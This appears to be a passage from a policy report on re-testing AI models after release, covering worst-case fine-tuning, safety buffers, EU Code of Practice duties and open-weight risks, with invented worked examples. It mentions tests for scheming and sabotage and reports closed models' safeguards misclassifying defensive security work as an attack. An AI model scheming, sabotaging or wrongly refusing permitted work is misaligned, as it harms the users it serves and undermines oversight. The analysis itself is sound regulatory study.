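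Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Their training sets were fairly small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what those models could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the release added little.

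### Can such a test cover methods that do not exist yet?

A worst-case test accounts for some later gains if the developer's private methods are better than those available to outsiders. OpenAI used the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models, and few attackers had anything comparable in 2025, so some methods that outsiders discovered in the following year may not have improved on OpenAI's result. A developer without such a lead cannot rely on its test to account for later gains.

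The Qwen case shows the limits of worst-case testing. If Alibaba had run such a test in September 2024 by fine-tuning its model on ordinary solutions to mathematics problems, it could have done this well and still missed the gain from long worked reasoning, because the models that later supplied the examples were not yet public.

In the gpt-oss study, several methods for improving the model's cybersecurity performance added at most four points, which is some evidence that no easy gains were left at the time. But all the methods were known in 2025, and the researchers note that better scaffolds had helped in other studies. They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. That many attempts may be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live network.

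Because open weights stay the same after release, later tests can show how much a worst-case test missed. In a hypothetical example, a developer's worst-case test raises a model's score from 40 to 46 before release. Two years later, a public institute fine-tunes the same weights with current methods and gets 58. The first test missed 12 points, and a regulator could use that figure to set the buffer for similar models. Until several models have been checked this way, the buffer should be added to the worst-case score to allow for new methods. With a threshold of 60 and a 15-point buffer, this model would have passed if the buffer were added to its ordinary score of 40, but failed if it were added to its worst-case score of 46.

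### Similar tests in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, ran a comparable test before releasing Inkling in July 2026. The lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities, and early access for four outside organisations. One of these, FAR.AI, tested for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work. Another, Apollo Research, looked for behaviours such as scheming and sabotage.

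The company concluded in its model card that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The card gives no scores for the dangerous-capability tests, so outsiders cannot use it to calculate how far the model was from any threshold.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) would require worst-case fine-tuning before any open-weight release. It also recommends that developers consider the range of versions others may create, for instance by compressing the model or merging it with another. Two companies' tests do not show that worst-case fine-tuning is normal practice, and the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index found no mention of elicitation methods for several other developers that have published model weights.

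### Who has to re-test a downloaded model?

An open-source licence does not exempt a model's developer from the EU's rules on systemic risk, according to the trade news site PPC Land. A developer that has signed the Code and still offers the weights must therefore update its report when it has reasonable grounds to doubt its earlier assessment, as it would for a hosted model.

The Code's monitoring duty ends when the developer stops offering the model. The developer of an open-weight model could therefore delete the download page and argue that the duty had ended, even though thousands of copies remained in use. A developer that feared a bad re-test result would then have a reason to withdraw the model quietly, which would not make anyone safer.

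In the recitals, Samwald and colleagues call for developers to assess risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which could include the time after withdrawal. But a recital is a weak basis for extending a duty beyond its defined end. It would be better for the Code to set a minimum period, such as three years from the first publication of the weights, whether or not the developer still offers them.

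People who modify a model take over these duties only in exceptional circumstances, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the model's "provider", the AI Act's term for the party responsible for it, if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the modifier cannot estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

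The limit is high compared with the computation a useful modification needs. An H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in this kind of training, so the s1 fine-tuning used no more than 2.5 × 10^19 operations, less than a thousandth of the smaller fallback limit. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback limit is 3.3 × 10^24 operations. At $3 per chip-hour, the smallest budget in OpenAI's study, $1 million, buys at most 1.2 × 10^24 operations, so an attacker with that budget could train such a model extensively without becoming its provider.

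A new scaffold uses no training compute and leaves the weights unchanged, so neither its author nor a company that hosts the model with it becomes a provider under this guideline. A regulator might successfully argue that someone who fine-tunes a model with little compute is a provider, on the grounds that the one-third figure is only indicative and the real test is a significant change in capability. That argument would not apply to a scaffold's author, who has not modified the model.

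The table summarises the likely position for a model with systemic risk whose developer has signed the Code.

| What has happened | Who owes a new assessment |
|---|---|
| A new scaffold appears and the developer still offers the weights | The developer, once it has reasonable grounds to doubt the old one |
| A new scaffold appears after the developer has withdrawn the weights | Probably nobody |
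| Someone fine-tunes the model with less than a third of its training compute | Normally not the modifier |
| Someone fine-tunes it with more than a third | The modifier |

In the last case, the modifier's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification, but the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The one-third rule never applies to the original developer, because any later training by that developer counts as part of the same model's life cycle, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

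### Who is best placed to run the test?

The developer knows the model best and has the original scaffold, tasks and training software. But it has little reason to look for problems in a product it can no longer fix. It may also have closed down, or be based in a country where the regulator has no practical influence.

A public institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute can re-test an open-weight model without anyone's permission. It can download the weights, confirm that they match the original release, remove the safeguards and apply any testing method. It would need the developer's cooperation to do much of this with a hosted model. RAND's tests show that an outside organisation can do such work. The main limits are staff and computing, since a worst-case study on the scale of OpenAI's could cost more than $1 million. An institute may also lack training methods as advanced as a leading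 developer's.

A hosting platform serves copies of the model to paying customers, so it can see which scaffolds and modified versions are becoming popular. It has the hardware to run simple tests cheaply. But it earns money from the models it would be testing, and it cannot see copies on private machines. Most platforms probably also lack the expertise to judge dangerous work in biology.

A public institute is the best choice to lead the re-test, with help from developers and large hosts. A rule could require developers to deposit their original tasks, scaffolds and results with the institute before publishing the weights, so that the institute still has them if the company closes. Large hosts could report which modified versions their customers use most. The institute should test some of these versions as well as the original, because fine-tuning may already have brought them closer to the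 threshold.

### What a re-test can achieve without a recall

Suppose the hypothetical model that scored 40 in January had public weights, and an institute finds in September that it scores 61 on computer-security tasks. The institute can warn the organisations most exposed to attack before it publishes anything. If the model has become good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, those organisations can use it to find and repair such flaws before attackers do.

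In biology, defenders can make other steps of an attack harder. Guerra points out that getting information from a model is only one small step, because an attacker must still obtain materials, build the agent and release it. RAND's strategy includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and monitoring for misuse. A re-test that reveals dangerous abilities could lead companies that sell DNA to check certain orders more closely.

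Hosting platforms can limit access to their own copies, for instance by requiring identification or blocking the new scaffold. This helps most with large models. Someone who wants to run Inkling without a host needs some skill and the money to rent or buy a small cluster of expensive chips. A well-funded group would manage this easily, and the limits don't stop anyone from running a small model on their own laptop.

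The result can also guide later releases. If the old model gained 21 points in eight months, its developer should not publish a successor that starts only 15 points below the threshold. Other developers with similar models would need the same information. These uses justify re-testing widely used open-weight models, but a re-test cannot undo a release, so it cannot replace a careful decision beforehand.

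### The case against a larger buffer

A larger buffer would keep some useful and harmless models from the public. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models. For example, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on some closed models had misclassified its work as an attack, according to CBS News. Thinking Machines Lab adds that open models keep expertise from concentrating in a few companies and let outsiders inspect and revise the choices made in training.

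Opponents can also argue that a regulator should count only the risk that a release adds. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, an attacker gains little from another one. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both relied on this argument, which is good for any single release but weaker over a series of them. If the best open model scores 40 and each new one adds 3 points, the seventh reaches 61, although every developer can truthfully say it added little. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well. A rule could accept the argument only while the new model's worst-case score, plus the buffer, stays below the threshold.

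How long the buffer must last depends on whether developers keep releasing stronger open-weight models. If a better one appears within a year, attackers will probably switch to it, and a buffer for one year of gains would be enough. At 3x a year, that is 3x rather than the 27x needed for three years. This is plausible for the recent past, when developers released stronger open models quickly. But if a threshold stops the release of more dangerous models, the last model below it remains the best one attackers can download, and they have reason to keep improving it. The buffer must then last longer.

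These objections support a modest buffer when comparable weights are already public and a larger one when a release would be clearly ahead of them. A staged release can reduce the conflict. Thinking Machines Lab proposes starting with monitored access or hosted fine-tuning and widening access as evidence accumulates. In the example where gains halve each year, a model gains 3x in its first year and at most another 3x afterwards. If the developer hosts the model for that year and then re-tests it, the buffer for publishing the weights falls from 9x to 3x. Users who want to run the model themselves have to wait a year, and by then they may want a different one.

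## Choosing between a larger buffer and repeated testing

With a larger buffer, a developer adds safeguards before a model becomes dangerous, but also adds them to some models that never become dangerous. With repeated testing, the developer restricts only models that have crossed the threshold, but by then people may have had a dangerous model for months.

### Four rules applied to one model

Suppose the invented model that scored 40 in January, against a threshold of 60, gains 3 points at the end of each quarter from small improvements in public methods, and another 15 in September (month 8) from the new scaffold. Its score is then 43 in month 3, 46 in month 6, 61 in month 8 and 67 in month 12.

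The table shows four rules, each applied on its own. The regulator applies the buffers only once, at release. In the re-tests, the developer uses the best public methods, compares the score with the threshold without a buffer, and gets the result within the month.

| Rule | When the developer must add safeguards | Months above the threshold without them | Months of safeguards before the model needs them |
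|---|---|---|---|
| 15-point buffer | Never | Every month from month 8 | None |
| 25-point buffer | First day | None | 8 |
| Test every six months | Month 12 | 4 | None |
| Test within 30 days of a new method | Month 9 | 1 | None |

With the 15-point buffer, safeguards apply from a score of 45, so the model passes in January and nobody notices when it later crosses the threshold. With the 25-point buffer, safeguards apply from 35, so the model gets them in January. A 20-point buffer would have been just enough, but nobody could have known that in January.

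The 30-day duty looks best here because the scaffold was public and its effect was large. Without the scaffold, the model would still reach 61 in month 21 through the quarterly gains. Each improvement behind those gains might look too small to require a test, so a developer with only the 30-day duty might never notice the crossing. Six-monthly tests would reveal it in month 24.

Both testing rules fail if an attacker writes the scaffold and keeps it secret. In month 12 the developer would get a score of 52 with public methods and conclude that the model was safe. Of the four rules, only the 25-point buffer protects people in that case.

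### How long a crossing goes unnoticed

Let I be the interval between tests, and T the time the developer needs to run a test and put safeguards in place. If crossings fall evenly in time, the wait for the next test averages half the interval, so

average exposure = I/2 + T.

The longest exposure is I + T. The next table assumes that a test takes a month and new safeguards take two weeks, about as long as Anthropic needed for its new Fable 5 filter.

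| Interval between tests | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 7.5 months | 13.5 months |
| 6 months | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 2.5 months |

Moving from six-monthly to quarterly tests saves a month and a half on average, while moving from quarterly to monthly tests saves only one more month and triples the number of tests. At that point, it may take fewer resources to shorten T, for instance by requiring interim limits as soon as a quick test gives a worrying result.

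This rule assumes that a test always reveals a crossing. If each test has an independent chance d of revealing it, the average exposure rises by I(1 − d)/d. A careful test every six months with a 90% chance of revealing a crossing leaves an average exposure of 5.2 months, compared with 6 months for a hasty test every three months with a 50% chance. Anthropic had a similar worry when it moved from three-monthly to six-monthly evaluations in 2024. If the developer uses the same weak scaffold every time, the chances are not independent, and it may never find the crossing.

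### The same model with open weights

If the weights are public, discovering that the model has crossed the threshold does not end the exposure. If people keep using the model for three years, it will be above the threshold for 28 of those months, from month 8 to month 36, whether the developer tests it in month 9, in month 12 or not at all.

The 25-point buffer would have stopped the release, but it would not stop every release that turns out badly. A model that scored 34 in January would pass, and with the same gains it would reach 55 in month 8 and 61 in month 12, which leaves two years of exposure.

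A buffer for the whole three years would have to cover 36 points of quarterly gains and the 15-point jump, 51 points in all, so a developer could publish only models that score below 9. If the quarterly gains halve each year, they never add up to more than 24 points. A 39-point buffer would then cover those gains and still only one jump, and the developer could publish models that score below 21.

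The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) partly addressed this. It would have had developers plan how to withdraw a model, but only "where not openly released", and it suggested a closed release before any open one. It would also have required developers of open-source models to keep monitoring them after retirement, which the final Code does not require. Longer monitoring would have helped people prepare for an attack but would not have shortened the 28 months.

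### What should move the choice

The choice should depend most on how serious the possible harm is. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that the seriousness of the harm should help determine how strong the evidence must be, and warns against treating validation as a one-time certificate. In the invented case, let H be the expected harm from each month above the threshold without safeguards, and S the loss from each month of unnecessary safeguards. Suppose there is a 10% chance of the jump in month 8. Without the jump, the model ends the year at 52 and never needs safeguards.

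Over that year, the 25-point buffer requires eight months of unnecessary safeguards if the jump happens and twelve if it doesn't, an average of 11.6S. Six-monthly tests leave four months of exposure if the jump happens, which has a one-in-ten chance, so the average is 0.4H. Leaving aside the cost of the tests, the buffer is better than six-monthly tests if H is more than 29 times S. The 30-day duty leaves only one month of exposure, so the buffer is better than that duty if H is more than 116 times S. A regulator who can detect crossings quickly therefore has less reason to impose a large buffer.

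This calculation treats four months of exposure as four times as bad as one month, which is reasonable for fraud or break-ins that victims can repair. It is a poor guide to irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous virus, because a single month might be enough to cause it. For such harms, a regulator should lean towards the buffer even for a hosted model. The same applies if the developer cannot withdraw access quickly, for example because several cloud companies serve their own copies.

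Predictable gains make both approaches work better. If new methods added exactly one point a month, a small buffer would be enough, and the regulator could schedule the next test for shortly before the model was expected to cross the threshold. If gains come in jumps, a buffer large enough to cover them restricts many harmless models, so re-testing after each important new method is usually better for hosted models. For open-weight models, the same uncertainty is a reason to delay publication.

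The cost of testing affects how often to test. Let K be the cost of one test and c the chance of a crossing per month. More frequent tests cost more but shorten the exposure, and the total cost is lowest when the interval is

I = √(2K / cH).

At the earlier illustrative price of $71,000 for comparing two methods on one model, with a 10% yearly chance of crossing and harm of $1 million a month, the best interval between tests is about four months. If the harm is $10 million a month, the best interval is about 40 days. Nobody knows H or c well, but the square root reduces the effect of errors. If the regulator estimates the harm at a quarter of its true value, the interval will be only twice as long as it should be.

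The last consideration is legal certainty. A developer can plan for a fixed date or a numerical buffer, but it may not know whether a new scaffold is important enough to require a test. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, welcomed the final EU Code as a chance for legal certainty but criticised its testing duties as very broad and vaguely worded. This is a fair objection to triggers such as "materially improve the state of the art", but a weaker one to testing on fixed dates.

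### Microsoft's objection to six-monthly reports

Early in 2025, one of the companies the Code would cover argued against fixed dates. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page statement in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that the draft's six-monthly reports on "adherence and adequacy assessments" are "not risk-based" and would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing redundant documents.

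The statement does not name its author, but according to its entry in the register, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2026), it came from Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent it to the federal economics ministry on 10 February 2025. As an alternative, Microsoft proposed that developers report on updates to their safety frameworks, and update their reports on individual models "as deemed necessary based on major shifts in a model's risk profile".

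The objection concerns two assessments that a developer could do without running the model. In an adequacy assessment, the developer would have checked every six months whether its safety framework was still good enough. In an adherence assessment, it would have checked six months after a model's release whether it had followed the framework. The re-tests were in a different part of the draft, Measure 6.4, which called for a new risk assessment at least every six months. Its suggested targets were to re-run all evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier and half of those relevant to lower tiers. The statement does not mention this measure, though it asks for all measures and targets to be less prescriptive.

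Microsoft promises in its own framework to re-evaluate models at least every six months, so its position may be that developers should test regularly but report only when something important has changed. That distinction is sensible because, in the invented case, the month-6 test gives 46, and if the rule has no buffer, the regulator would learn little from a long report on that result. If developers had to report major shifts, the regulator could also learn of the September scaffold in October, three months before the next fixed date.

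The weakness is that "as deemed necessary" leaves the decision to the developer, which cannot know that a model's risk has shifted unless it tests. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, gives a reason to doubt that companies will act promptly on outside information. Campos, who founded SaferAI, recalls that someone tested the addresses that companies had set up for vulnerability reports after voluntary commitments in 2023. Some companies answered, but he thinks almost none fixed the problems. This recollection from a talk is weak evidence, but it fits his explanation that companies neglect safety work because they have other priorities, and that regulation makes it a higher priority.

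A drafter could address most of Microsoft's objection by separating testing from reporting. The developer would run the tests every six months and send a one-page notice if the score had risen by less than, say, 5 points. Only a larger rise would require a full report.

### The case for fixed intervals

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the best-known early proposal for regular re-tests in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They suggested repeating a lightweight risk assessment of released models, for example every three months, to take account of new ways to enhance them. They also wanted developers to follow publications about new methods and to keep the legal and technical ability to withdraw a model at short notice. Markus Anderljung later helped lead the drafting of the EU Code.

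In the invented case, a quarterly test would reveal the crossing in month 9, as the 30-day duty does, and nobody would have to decide whether the scaffold was a major advance. Microsoft could object that most of these tests would find nothing, but such a test still confirms that the model is below the threshold, and the developer can't know in advance which tests will find nothing. The more serious problem is that a lightweight test may miss a gain that appears only in long runs.

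Regular reporting is evidently manageable for at least one leading company, since Anthropic has chosen to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. A smaller developer might find the same schedule much harder to keep. Since version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of these reports, according to Anthropic's list of updates.

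The final EU Code gave each side part of what it wanted. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), released in March, dropped all numerical targets, including those for re-running evaluations. Twelve digital industry associations still found its reporting duties too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Under the final version, developers must assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt them, according to the law firm Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. But the Code still requires developers to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions. Microsoft signed it by the end of July, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025).

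The recitals still support both positions. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, one recital calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk, which supports Microsoft's argument. Another applies the precautionary principle to risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, which favours testing before there is evidence of a major shift.

### The case for larger margins

The second draft also required a "considerable" safety margin to account for under-elicitation, possible improvements after release and general uncertainty. The final Code requires an "appropriate" margin. *Training Compute Thresholds* earlier suggested a margin of about tenfold for future enhancements.

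The best argument for a large buffer is that it works even if nobody notices a new method. It does not depend on a diligent developer, a well-staffed regulator or an attacker who publishes their tools. However, nobody can yet say how large the buffer should be. Davidson and colleagues wanted growth data partly to help design buffers. Those data would come from re-testing old models, so a regulator who prefers buffers still needs some repeated testing to set their size.

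### Assessments that lapse when an assumption fails

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a stricter system in *Declare and Justify*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. Developers would publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and outside experts would review the justifications. If the justifications were inadequate, development and certain kinds of deployment would stop.

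One of these assumptions is that the testers drew out enough of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart think a developer may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people if its testers have better access to the model than the public does. For example, the testers might fine-tune a version without safety training, while customers can use only a monitored service. This argument does not apply to an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can do what the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify the assumption for a model that might cause harm on its own.

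Another of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions is that, when developers use early warning signs to predict dangerous abilities in future models, the buffer between the warning sign and the danger will be large enough, and the tests frequent enough, for someone to notice in time. They point out that no method exists for predicting the size of this buffer, or whether there will be one. There is also no method for predicting whether a released model will show later gains, or how large they will be.

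In the invented case, the developer might declare in January its assumption that no public method adds more than 5 points to the score in any quarter. The September scaffold would prove that assumption false, and the assessment would lapse. The developer would then have to justify the model's release again, and the regulator would not have to prove that the model was dangerous. If the rule also required interim limits from the day the assumption failed, the exposure could fall from a month to a few days. But someone would still have to run the scaffold on the old model to learn that the assumption had failed.

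The main objection is that the system could stop almost everything. Barnett and Thiergart say that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. They would answer that regulators should not accept a safety argument based on unjustified assumptions, and that tests can provide useful information without supporting a claim of safety. Their position is strongest for the most severe risks. For other risks, a failed assumption could lead to a re-test within 30 days and temporary limits.

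### Combining a buffer with re-tests

A combined rule applies the buffer again at every re-test. One option is a buffer large enough to last until the next test. With tests every six months and steady gains of 3 points a quarter, that buffer would be 6 points, or about 8 if it must also cover six weeks for testing and response. The next table applies several versions of the rule to the invented case, also with six-monthly tests.

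| January score | Buffer | When the developer must add safeguards | Months above the threshold without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 points | Month 12 | 4 |
| 40 | 15 points | Month 6 | None |
| 38 | 15 points | Month 12 | 3 |
| 40 | 21 points | First day | None |

The 6-point buffer covers the steady gains, but the model passes the month-6 test with a score of 46 and crosses the threshold two months later. The result would be worse if the scaffold were secret, because the developer would measure 52 in month 12, still below the line of 54, and would add safeguards only in month 18, after ten months of exposure.

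The 15-point buffer works this time, though it failed when the regulator applied it only at release. By month 6, quarterly gains have raised the model's score to 46, one point above the line of 45, so the developer adds safeguards two months before the scaffold appears. This is partly luck, because with one attempt at each of 100 tasks, a model whose true score is 46 would pass nearly 40% of the time by scoring 44 or less.

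A model that starts at 38, and so looks safer, gets past the combined rule. It scores 44 in month 6, 59 when the scaffold appears in month 8, and 62 in month 9, when it crosses the threshold. The developer finds out in month 12. The combined rule fails this way whenever a model's gain between two tests is larger than the buffer. Here the quarterly gains and the jump from the scaffold add 21 points between months 6 and 12. A 21-point buffer would cover that gain, but it would also restrict the original model from the first day, eight months early.

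According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert threshold "if the rate of progress suggests our safety buffer is no longer adequate". The word "may" leaves the company free to do nothing. Such changes would help if the quarterly gains grew from 3 points to 5 and then 8, because each test would give some warning, but they would not help with the September scaffold, since progress up to month 6 was exactly as expected. The review also calls for more detail, such as the forecasts the company used to make sure its buffer was wide enough.

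Adding the 30-day duty to the 15-point buffer and the six-monthly tests closes most of the remaining gap for a hosted model. The developer of the model that started at 38 would test it by month 9, around the time it crosses, and could add safeguards almost at once. If the scaffold were secret, the developer would still add safeguards at month 12, after three months of exposure, because that month's test with public methods would give 50, above the line of 45.

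None of these combinations protects people once the weights are public. If the model that started at 40 were open-weight, the developer would learn in month 6, two months before the crossing, that the model had used up its 15-point buffer, but the developer could not add safeguards to downloaded copies.
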